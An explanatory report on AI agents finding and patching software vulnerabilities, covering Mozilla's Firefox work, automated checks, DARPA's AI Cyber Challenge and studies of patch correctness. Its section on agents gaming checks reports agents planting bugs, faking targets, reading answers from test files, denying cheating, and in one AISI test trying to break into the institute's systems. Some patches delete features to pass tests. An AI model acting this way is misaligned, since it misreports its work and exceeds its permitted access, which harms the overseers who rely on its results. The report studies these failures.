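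The test left out the sandbox, so an attacker using any of the 181 exploits would still have to escape it and get past the operating system's defences to take over a Firefox user's computer. This is less reassuring than it was in March, because Mozilla's own search has since shown that AI can also find sandbox escapes. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that the ability to build exploits was not confined to one company by having an open-weight model build them from published Firefox fixes.

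Defenders still had an advantage in April, but this time it was because Mozilla could use the unreleased Mythos Preview to fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. This kind of head start goes to whoever gets a model first, and it ends when comparable models become widely available.

### Mozilla's case that defenders can win

Mozilla drew a more hopeful conclusion, which does not depend on exploits being hard to build. In *The zero-days are numbered*, published with Firefox 150, Mozilla argues that attackers have had the advantage because a browser has too much code for defenders to search completely. An attacker needs only one flaw, and someone willing to pay for months of expert work could find one that the defenders' automatic tools had missed. At best, Mozilla could make such attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them, and even they would hesitate to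 waste them.

AI changes this, according to Mozilla, because machines can now find flaws that once took an expert reading the code. If every flaw becomes cheap to find, attackers can no longer rely on months of expensive work to find one that defenders don't know about. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not. It had also seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, so it doubts that future models will reveal whole new kinds of flaws that humans can't understand. Firefox's developers designed it in separate parts so that people could reason about it. Mozilla writes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," because it infers that the flaws are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all.

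The last step of Mozilla's argument is the weakest. The number of flaws may be finite but still very large, and developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws. While the search goes on, attackers can still exploit the flaws that remain. Mozilla admits in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding bugs may grow as fast as the tools improve. Even if the argument is right about Firefox, it may not apply to software whose makers can't afford such a search or whose users install updates slowly.

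### Whether new findings have fallen

If Mozilla is clearing Firefox of flaws, the number it finds should eventually drop. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet found all the hidden bugs. At that point it was searching files and functions chosen using both human judgement and automatic signals, so much of the code may have received less attention.

The later figures are incomplete, but they show no return to 2025 levels. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported 167 security fixes in Firefox 159, released on October 27, more than five times as many as in a typical month of 2025. Firefox 158, released two weeks earlier, had fixes of its own, so October's total was higher, but it is unclear whether it reached April's 423.

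The flaws do not seem to have become less serious either. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 of the 167 as high severity, 52 as moderate and 7 as low. The high-severity share, about two-thirds, is almost the same as among the 271 in April.

Comparisons between releases need care because Mozilla has changed both its counting and its timetable. It used to put many internally found memory bugs under one CVE. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 bugs, so a count of CVEs would have missed nearly all of them. By October, every bug had its own CVE, as Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains. A rise in Firefox CVEs between spring and autumn could therefore come from the new counting alone. The comparison with April's 423 is safer because that figure is a count of individual bugs.

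Firefox now has a new version every two weeks, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026), so a count for one release covers only part of a month. Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reported 76 vulnerabilities at the end of September, less than half the number in Firefox 159 a month later. Counts vary this much between releases, so inferring a trend from any two of them is risky. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, say only that many recent releases have had more security fixes, and warn against judging a product's security by CVE counts.

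Some of the new findings come from other models. OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox and suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). So the earlier searches, including those with Mythos Preview, had not found everything a model could find. Some of the 81 may have been in code that nobody had searched thoroughly or that was written since April.

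This makes it hard to estimate how many flaws are left from the number of findings. Suppose a hypothetical program has 1,000 flaws and the best available model can recognise 400 of them. Once developers have fixed those 400, the model will find almost nothing, and the program will look clean despite its 600 remaining flaws. If a better model then finds 300 more, the count will jump even though the program is safer than it has ever been. A fall in the number of Firefox fixes would therefore not prove that Mozilla had cleared the code. Mozilla may still be able to clear it despite the high number in October.

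The overlap between separate searches would be better evidence of how many flaws remain. If two searches each find 100 flaws and 80 are the same, there are probably not many others of the kind they can find. A standard estimate multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 125 flaws in total. If only 10 are the same, the estimate is 1,000. The true number could be higher in both cases, because two models may find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. OpenAI's figure of 81 leaves out flaws that others had already found, so it cannot be used to measure overlap.

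More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes in the spring. By November, security fixes were taking 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to foreign press coverage cited in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). This is despite the team's free access to advanced models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, remains fairly optimistic and thinks AI is advancing fast enough for the team to repair flaws before attackers can use them.

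## Why a fast, trusted check improves an agent's search

Mozilla's search system ran test cases as well as reading code, so it could drop suspected flaws that it failed to reproduce. Anthropic calls this kind of check a task verifier, meaning a trusted way to confirm that an agent's output achieves its goal. A test copy of Firefox with a built-in sanitizer is a task verifier for memory-corruption bugs, because it reports a bad memory access regardless of what the agent believes about the code.

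### How the loop works

An agent with a task verifier works in rounds. It proposes something, such as a web page it expects to crash the browser. The test harness runs the page, and the agent reads the result, revises the page and tries again. *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) describes a search in which Mozilla's agent finally crashed Firefox on its fourteenth try.

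A fast, trusted check helps the agent find its mistakes early. Suppose it wrongly believes that a program accepts file names of any length, and plans ten steps around that belief. If it can run the program, it learns about the error at the first step and doesn't waste the other nine. A check also makes it worthwhile to try many times, and it removes false reports before a person has to read them. Two examples with invented numbers show how large these last two effects can be.

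### Illustration: a hundred attempts

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of triggering a certain bug on each independent attempt. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%.

Without a check, the agent has 100 candidate inputs and nobody knows which ones work. On average about two do, so a person who picks one at random has a 2% chance of getting a good one. A harness that runs all 100 will find any that work.

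A faster check lets the agent make more attempts in the time available. If each attempt takes a minute, the agent can make all 100 in under two hours. If each takes an hour, all 100 take more than four days, and an agent with only ten hours can make ten attempts, which give it an 18% chance of success. If each attempt costs money, the agent's budget limits the number of attempts in the same way.

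Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that learns from each failure should do better on later tries, but a model can also fail every time for the same reason. An average success rate of 2% might mean that the model always triggers 2 bugs out of 100 and never the other 98, in which case more attempts wouldn't trigger any more bugs.

### Illustration: ten thousand suspects

Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw might be, and 100 of them contain one. A model flags 90% of the real flaws (90 reports) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 places (495 reports). Only about 15% of its 585 reports are right, even though it classifies most places correctly.

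If a check then rejects 99% of the false reports, about 5 remain alongside the 90 real ones, so about 95% of the reports that reach the maintainers are real.

This assumes that the check confirms every real flaw, but an agent may fail to reproduce some of them. If the check also threw out 30 of the 90 real flaws, 92% of the remaining reports would still be right, but 30 flaws would go unreported. A low rate of false alarms therefore doesn't show that a search has been thorough.

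### Experiments on security tasks

Researchers had seen the value of outside checks before agents became good at security work. Brown and colleagues' *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that models solved many more programming problems when given hundreds of attempts, but that this gain was much harder to use where no automatic check could pick out the right answer. Huang and colleagues' *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models often failed to improve their answers by reviewing them without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. Newer experiments show that the amount agents gain from running code varies greatly.

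He, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RedTeam*, built a system at Google in which several agents plan an attack, carry it out in an isolated environment and evaluate the result. They then removed one part at a time. The table shows the results when agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro could no longer run anything.

| Task | Success with execution | Success without execution |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 59.1% | 17.5% |
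| BountyBench, exploiting flaws | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| BountyBench, finding flaws | 12.5% | 0% |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 31.5% | 14.3% |

Removing the ability to run code hurt performance more than removing any other part, including the system's memory of earlier tasks. But this comparison overstates the value of checking, because the agent also runs code to do the task itself. In Cybench, the agent has to capture hidden text, which it may be unable to do without running its attack, even if its plan is right. CyberGym is probably a fairer test, since the agent only has to write an input for others to run, and execution still more than doubled the success rate there.

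On Cybench, success levelled off after about 17 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 13 with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro. One would expect this if attempts are not independent and some tasks are beyond the model.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a public CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software and tries to reproduce the flaw. It succeeded with 428 of 841 CVEs, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

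Ullah and colleagues then tested weaker versions of the system on 15 of the CVEs, all of which the full system had already reproduced consistently. Without feedback loops, so that each agent had only one try, the system reproduced 5 of the 15. When they removed a model that reviewed the automatic checks written by another agent, it reproduced 8, and false reproductions rose by 47%. Because of how the CVEs were chosen, any change could only lower the full system's score of 15, but the fall of two-thirds without feedback loops is still too large to dismiss.

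In tests before the main run, a successful reproduction took about 18 minutes and $2 on average, while failed ones averaged up to 35 minutes and $4. Failures took longer because an agent that hasn't succeeded keeps going until it gives up or reaches a limit. Ullah and colleagues therefore capped each attempt at 45 minutes and $5.

### Experiments in ordinary programming

Most of the programming experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent has to change the code to solve each problem. It is graded on tests it can't see, so it has to rely on the project's existing tests or write its own.

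Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed in *ExecCritic* that the quality of a test determines whether it helps. One agent wrote a test from the problem report. A second agent, which could not change the test, wrote the fix and revised it up to five times if it failed. The second agent always used the same small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, while the source of the tests varied. A good test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the correct repair, so the table also gives the share of problems for which each model wrote such a test.

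| Source of the test | Good tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% |

Poor tests were worse than no tests. If a test expects the wrong behaviour, an agent may spoil a correct fix to satisfy it.

A test can also be too easy, especially if the same agent writes both the fix and the test. Tao and colleagues give the example of a function that fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may fix and test the function only for ordinary lists, so the fix passes even though the original bug remains. Giving the two jobs to separate agents reduces this risk, but both may still misread the bug report in the same way.

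On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, even GPT-5.6 gained little from tests it wrote itself. Its success rate rose from 61.6% to 62.3% with its own tests, and to 73.4% with feedback from the official tests. Tao and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's problems often involve several behaviours and that one generated test covers too few of them.

Two other experiments found that running tests made hardly any difference. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 200 problems to three agents under five sets of rules, for 3,000 runs in all. When they stopped the two commercial agents from running the project's code, the share of problems solved fell by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code, for example, solved 64% with execution and 63% without it, in about half the time. The models might have remembered some solutions from training,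 so they also tested an open-weight model trained before the benchmark came out, which solved 10% either way.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, instead changed the instructions, encouraging some models to write new tests and discouraging others. They compared the results with earlier runs on the same 500 problems. The number of problems each model solved changed by 0 to 13, and none of the changes was significant. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

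These findings fit the security results better than they first appear to. In Lin and colleagues' runs, the commercial agents finished 54% to 66% of the problems with a single edit, so feedback had little to improve. Of the fixes that failed, 81% to 100% had passed the tests the agents chose to run. *REAgent* (2026) found that only 13% of tests from a simple AI method were correct, and that a more elaborate method raised this to between 23% and 46%.

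A sanitizer's result doesn't depend on the agent's understanding of the program, so if the agent has misread the code, the expected memory error won't appear. The benchmark's own tests are also independent of the agent's understanding, and they gave Tao and colleagues' agent its largest gain. Feedback therefore seems to help most when the first attempt usually fails and the check doesn't share the agent's mistakes. Searching for memory-corruption bugs meets both conditions unusually well.

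Slow checks weaken the case for running every test. Lin and colleagues note that a large test suite can take from several minutes to hours, and that each project needs its own working test environment. The weaker open-weight model did best when it could run only one well-chosen test. The output of many runs can also fill the limited amount of text a model can consider at once.

### Ptacek's argument about closed loops

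Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, thinks finding vulnerabilities may suit language models better than any other software problem. One reason he gives, in a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, is that the work has "closed loops". An agent does something to a program and uses the program's response to choose what to try next, without a person having to judge each step.

Ptacek's essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, which followed in March, extends the argument to exploits. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an agent can test it. Models have also learned the documented kinds of flaw from their training data, and an agent will keep searching as long as someone pays for it. Ptacek predicted that agents would soon do much of the work of high-end exploit developers. About a week later, Anthropic announced 181 Firefox exploits, which made the prediction look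 more plausible.

*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* adds that agents can now improve an exploit step by step. This makes some older defences less effective, because they worked mainly by making the attacker's job tedious.

Ptacek discussed the argument with experienced researchers, and none disputed its general direction. One thought that sandboxes and other layers of defence would keep bugs hard to exploit even when they were easy to find, and that agents would depend more on specialised analysis tools than Ptacek expected. Another pointed out that many techniques have never been written down, so models may not have learned them. A closed loop lets an agent test ideas, but the agent still has to come up with them.

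### What the check leaves open

A crash shows that a program failed on some input, but not that an attacker could supply that input or gain anything by it. Suppose an agent calls an internal function directly with a million characters of text and causes a buffer overflow. If the rest of the program never passes that function more than a thousand characters, an attacker can't trigger the overflow.

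A working exploit would settle both questions, but building one can take far more work than finding the bug. Failing to build one proves little, because someone else might succeed.

Many logic flaws have no automatic check. The online shop in the earlier example runs normally even while it shows customers each other's invoices. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models produced working proofs of concept for 68% to 72% of the web flaws in one test. But people still had to run some of the proofs by hand to give the models feedback, and the study calls reliable automatic validation an open challenge.

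Known logic flaws are easier to check than unknown ones because a CVE entry describes what an attacker can do, and an agent can turn that description into a test. An agent searching for unknown flaws has no such description. Ullah and colleagues' system turned a CVE entry into a test for a flaw in which a program failed to check a user's permissions. In one trial with 16 working exploits, it wrote accurate checks for 15, though four needed improvement after another model reviewed them.

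Some flaws outside memory corruption also give a clear signal. Ptacek reports that Carlini's method found a flaw in Ghost, a program for running websites, that let outsiders insert their own commands into its database queries. A test can detect such a flaw if the database returns data that should be private. The important distinction is therefore whether a machine can recognise the harm, which it often can with memory errors and sometimes can with other flaws.

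### Agents that game the check

An agent that works towards passing a test may find a way to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Vo writes that Mozilla's agents sometimes changed Firefox's source code to create a vulnerability they could report, or switched on unrealistic settings meant only for developers. The browser did crash, so the crash test alone could not detect these shortcuts. Mozilla added a second agent to look for them.

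Ullah and colleagues similarly found that when an agent failed to install the vulnerable software, it sometimes built a simplified imitation and worked on that instead. One round of criticism from a reviewing model could help with small mistakes, but five rounds failed to correct problems as basic as a fake target. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found the same habit in ordinary programming, where coding agents often fitted their work to the examples they could see and claimed to have finished without evidence.

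Cheating rates differ widely between models. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which they cheated. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that one agent, which had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using.

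| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates may not apply to vulnerability research, where the tasks and incentives differ. But even a low rate can matter in a large search. In a hypothetical search where an agent triggers a real bug in 2% of its runs and fakes one in 1%, a third of its apparent successes are false.

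In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks and audited every run for cheating. On average, the models passed the automatic check on 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test system's files. Stern warnings reduced the cheating but did not end it, and four models cheated more under some of the instructions against it.

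An earlier NIST review found cheating in just 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Those logs came from other work, and NIST warned that its detection tool might have missed cases. The gap between the two studies suggests that results without a careful audit may exaggerate what agents can do.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on some security tests. The models did not consistently admit it, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. One test was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its set-up. The model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

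More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI thinks training methods have a large influence. This suggests that developers can reduce cheating without making their models weaker. However, AISI also warns that a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to notice. A check that works today might therefore need replacing when its owner switches to a better model.

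### Whose checks are cheaper

Attackers can use task verifiers too. Anyone can download an open-source program, build a copy with a sanitizer and run as many tests as they can afford. For memory-corruption bugs in such software, attackers have almost the same check as defenders, and it costs them nearly as much to run.

Defenders have an advantage with software that isn't public because they have the source code and the developers' tests, know what the program is supposed to do, and can test openly on their own systems. But most teams have neither a signal as clear as a browser crash nor Firefox's years of investment in testing tools, so this advantage is smaller for an ordinary company than for Mozilla.

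Once someone has found a flaw, an attacker can often check their work more easily than a defender can. The attacker's goal often serves as the test, since an exploit meant to read a secret file either returns the file or doesn't. This can work for logic flaws too. A thief who receives another customer's invoice knows the attack worked, while the shop's own tools may not detect anything wrong. A defender who writes a fix has to check that the flaw is gone and that everything else still works, and the second check is much broader.

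False results also waste more of a defender's time than an attacker's. In the example with 585 reports, a maintainer who reads them without a check spends time on 495 false ones, while an attacker can have an agent try all 585 and ignore the failures. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that criminals can profit even if most of their attempts fail, because each attempt is so cheap. They conclude that defenders should build their own attacking agents and run them in controlled settings, which would let defenders use the attackers' simple test too.

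The attacker's last test is harder because it happens on the victim's real system. That system may differ from the attacker's copy, and a failed attempt can crash the program or alert the people who run it. This is a serious obstacle for a spy who wants to get into one well-guarded network unnoticed. It matters much less to a criminal who attacks thousands of poorly monitored systems and needs only a few attempts to work.

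## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and what a passing test proves about a patch

A crash can confirm that a flaw exists, but it is harder to confirm that a patch repairs it properly. The largest public test of AI repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest organised by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help.

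### The rules

The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, in real programs including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by members of the winning team, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that models could not recall the fixes from their training data. The systems had 12 hours for challenges that covered a whole program and 6 hours for those that covered only a recent change to the code. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models.

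The scoring favoured repair over discovery.

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 2 |
| Patch | 6 |
| Verdict on whether a given bug report is right | 1 |
| Bundle linking these items for one flaw | 7 (subtracted if any link is wrong) |

Points for the first three fell over time, reaching half their original value at the deadline. A patch counted only if it stopped every proof of concept that any team or the organisers had for that flaw, and then passed tests of the program's normal functions.

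The organisers also multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. This was lenient, since a team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its score, although a maintainer would not tolerate so many bad reports. Patches that broke the program carried no accuracy penalty, because the organisers assumed that a real project's own tests would catch them. Even so, the team Theori lost 16 points and second place because of the multiplier.

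### The results

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Systems in the semifinal a year earlier found 22 (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). CyberScoop gave lower percentages for the final because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws before correcting the number.

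No single system did this well. The winner, Team Atlanta, patched 31 flaws, according to *PatchIsland*, the paper on its patching system. It scored nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, but much of that lead came from reliability, because the second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues also found nine flaws that simple agents could patch in the laboratory but no team patched in the contest. For one, building Wireshark took most of the 30 minutes Team Atlanta's system allowed for each flaw.

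Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. An ordinary fuzzing set-up found 34 of the 63 in the laboratory. The contest systems found 22 others, often ones that required input in a complicated format. Zhang and colleagues credit these finds mainly to language models.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of them, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports 27 issues that outside engineers reproduced, but adds that some did not qualify as security problems. For example, the Apache POI project warns users to expect any kind of error when its Java library processes documents, so an input that produces an error isn't a vulnerability by the project's rules.

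DARPA said that teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. It contrasted that cost with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 is the cost of any successful submission, including a verdict on someone else's bug report, rather than a patch specifically. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That overestimates the cost of one fix, because seven teams were duplicating each other's work and the total includes the cost of finding the flaws.

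### What became of the systems

Teams had to agree to release their systems to be allowed to compete in the final, and all seven systems are now open source. Diecks explains in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that many were hard to reuse because they depended on the contest's own infrastructure. OSS-CRS, a project that grew out of the contest, provides a common way to run the systems on other computers and to use several together on one program.

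Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Nine of the vulnerabilities had fixes when Woeste wrote. Another finalist, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of those and patched 36. These results are better evidence of usefulness than the contest score, because the flaws were real and the maintainers did not have to accept them.

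### The two properties of a good patch

In its account of the Firefox work, Anthropic says a patching agent has to verify that the vulnerability is gone and that the program still does what it should. Its researchers built tools that tried to trigger the original bug again after each proposed fix and separately ran the program's test suite, which they found greatly improved the agent's patches. But they regard passing both checks as the minimum for a plausible patch, and advise maintainers to review such a patch as strictly as one from any outside contributor.

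An invented example shows why passing tests isn't enough to prove a patch correct. A program prints conference badges from guest files, each containing a name and, optionally, a nickname. It reserves space for 20 characters of nickname but copies the whole nickname, however long it is. Someone reports the bug with a proof of concept, a file with a 500-character nickname that crashes the program. The existing tests print several badges, none with a nickname.

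Here are three possible patches:

| Patch | 500-character nickname | Existing tests | 30-character nickname | Nickname "Bo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse nicknames over 400 characters | No crash | Pass | Still overflows | Prints |
| Delete the code for nicknames | No crash | Pass | No overflow | Missing from badge |
| Reserve as much room as the nickname needs | No crash | Pass | No overflow | Prints |

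All three patches pass both checks, but only the last one is right. To reject the other two, the developers need a different crashing input and a test of the feature that contained the bug.

Agents make both mistakes in real software. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. One part of mruby should have packed the arguments of a long function call into a list, but in certain cases it didn't, so another part treated an ordinary value as the list and read the wrong memory. An agent added a check where the crash happened but left the packing error in place, so a similar call could still cause a bad read. In nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, the Trail of Bits system prevented an overflow by deleting the code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

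### Patches rechecked by people

Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents the crash for each of the contest's 63 planted flaws, then had people review every patch that passed the automatic checks. Claude Code, running the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 53 patches that passed, and 20 of them (38%) were wrong. The other agent produced 57, and 26 of them (46%) were wrong. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

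Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the test with newer models. The team ran ten combinations of four agent programs and five models once each on the 63 flaws, then reviewed the results by hand. Every agent had up to three tries per flaw and could read the error output after each failure. The best combinations fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, up from 33 in the 2025 test of Claude Code. Depending on the combination, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed all the automatic checks were still wrong.

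The team sorted the 145 wrong patches by fault, and some had more than one. Of these, 55 changed something the program was supposed to do. Another 38 stopped the crash without fixing its cause, as when an agent enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the miscalculation that overflowed it. In 28, the patch added the right kind of check but made it too weak. Other patches relied on the length given in a packet, which an attacker can falsify.

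Two smaller studies had similar or worse results. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), reviewers examined 31 patches that GPT-4o had written for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and judged 14 of them wrong even though those 14 prevented a crash. The security company 1Password tested two models on six flaws. Only 26% of the patches fixed the flaw without changing how the program behaved, and another 20% fixed it but changed the behaviour, according to noze's *Model-generated patches*. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* adds that more than a third of the patches in its two best categories were still fragile, because they blocked one route to the dangerous code without removing the danger. 1Password tested so few flaws and models that its percentages may not apply to other software.

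### Patches rechecked by stronger tests

Reviewing hundreds of patches by hand is slow, so researchers have also tried to build better automatic checks. AutoPatchBench, a 2025 benchmark from Meta, fuzzes each patched program to look for further crashes and compares its behaviour with that of a correctly repaired version. Meta found that models sometimes "cheated" by removing or changing code so that the crash could not occur (*Introducing AutoPatchBench*, quoted by Hasnain).

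Shen and colleagues think AutoPatchBench's checks have weaknesses of their own. Its fuzzing explores the program broadly and seldom finds new ways to trigger the flaw being patched. The benchmark also compares what happens inside individual functions, so it may reject a good patch that achieves the same result in a different way.

Their own benchmark, PatchBench, has 213 tasks in C and C++. For each one, they generated many variations on the crashing input and checked that none of them crashed the patched program. They also ran harmless inputs and the project's own tests, and required the patched program to give the same output as a version they had repaired themselves. The table shows how much these extra checks reduced the scores of some of the 11 agents. OpenHands is an open-source agent program, and Atlantis and Buttercup are the contest systems from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits.

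| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 45.3% |

On average, about 45% of the patches that stopped the crash were wrong in some other way. The crash test was also a poor way to rank the agents, because GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced slightly fewer good patches.

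These rates are probably worse than for ordinary bugs, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. An agent that simply adds a check where the program crashed will usually fail such a task. Developers would also have caught some of the failures by running the project's own tests, which a fifth of the patches failed. But in about 8% of the tasks, the patch passed everything except the comparison of outputs. Shen and colleagues examined all 18 of Codex's patches in this group and found that none fixed the vulnerability.

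Models may have remembered developers' fixes for the flaws in older benchmarks, which would also inflate the agents' scores. On SEC-bench, which uses publicly known flaws, Codex stopped 97.3% of the crashes, but about a quarter of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' fixes. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code, after which close matches almost disappeared.

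Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. The agents could check whether the original crash still occurred but could not run the hidden tests, so they probably had little reason to continue once the crash was gone.

The contest's specialised systems also did worse than general coding agents. Buttercup solved 42.7% of the tasks, fewer than Codex did with the same GPT-5.6 Sol model. Shen and colleagues partly blame designs made for weaker models. For example, one component of Atlantis could change only one function per patch.

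### Whether anyone reviews the patches

Human review can catch errors that tests miss, but it doesn't always happen. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined nearly 34,000 changes that agents had proposed to popular software projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from agents, and the remaining 16% had a recorded human review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share reviewed by humans is probably higher.

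*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared changes that agents and people wrote to make programs faster. Projects accepted 57% of the agents' changes and 65% of the people's. They merged half of the accepted agent changes within about two minutes, too little time for a careful review. Neither study is about security patches, which maintainers may examine more closely. But a project that accepts agents' fixes this quickly would be relying almost entirely on its tests.

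### Patching tools in use

Companies are already using agents to repair their own software. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code and can propose fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Google's CodeMender and OpenAI's Codex Security also propose fixes.

Anthropic says the work went faster than its open-source patching largely because these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic did not report how many proposed fixes the customers rejected or how many later turned out to be faulty. At the 20% to 40% error rate in Team Atlanta's tests, 420 to 840 of the 2,100 fixes would be wrong. The real number could be much lower, since the companies' developers know the code and can reject bad patches.

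### Why a quick test settles more for the attacker

An exploit needs to work only once, while a patch must not break anything for anyone who installs it. If a patch goes to a million computers and makes the program fail on one in 10,000, the developers have 100 failures to deal with, and some of the affected owners may put off the next update. An exploit that works on one in 10,000 of the same computers gets the attacker into 100 of them, and the attacker can ignore the rest.

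An attacker knows at once whether an exploit worked, but a developer whose patch stops a crash doesn't yet know whether the patch is good. In PatchBench, only 55% of the patches that stopped a crash were good.

Developers can run stronger tests, but Shen and colleagues' comparison of outputs needs a correctly repaired version of the program, which doesn't exist yet for a new flaw. A developer can compare the patched program with the old one instead, but a correct patch sometimes has to change the program's behaviour, so a difference could be a mistake or part of the fix. When Shen and colleagues reviewed the patches that had passed the full set of tests, they found that 7.1% of Codex's still left part of the flaw's cause in place.

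An incomplete patch can also help attackers. Anyone who sees the new 400-character limit in the badge program might try a nickname of 399 characters.

Using several agents reduces the problem somewhat. Team Atlanta collected patches from different agents for the same flaw and had a model choose the best, without telling it which were correct. The chosen patches were at least as good overall as those of the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. A bad patch is easier to spot next to a simpler one that repairs the cause. But this works only if at least one agent finds the right fix, and all 11 agents in PatchBench failed the same 67 of its 213 tasks.

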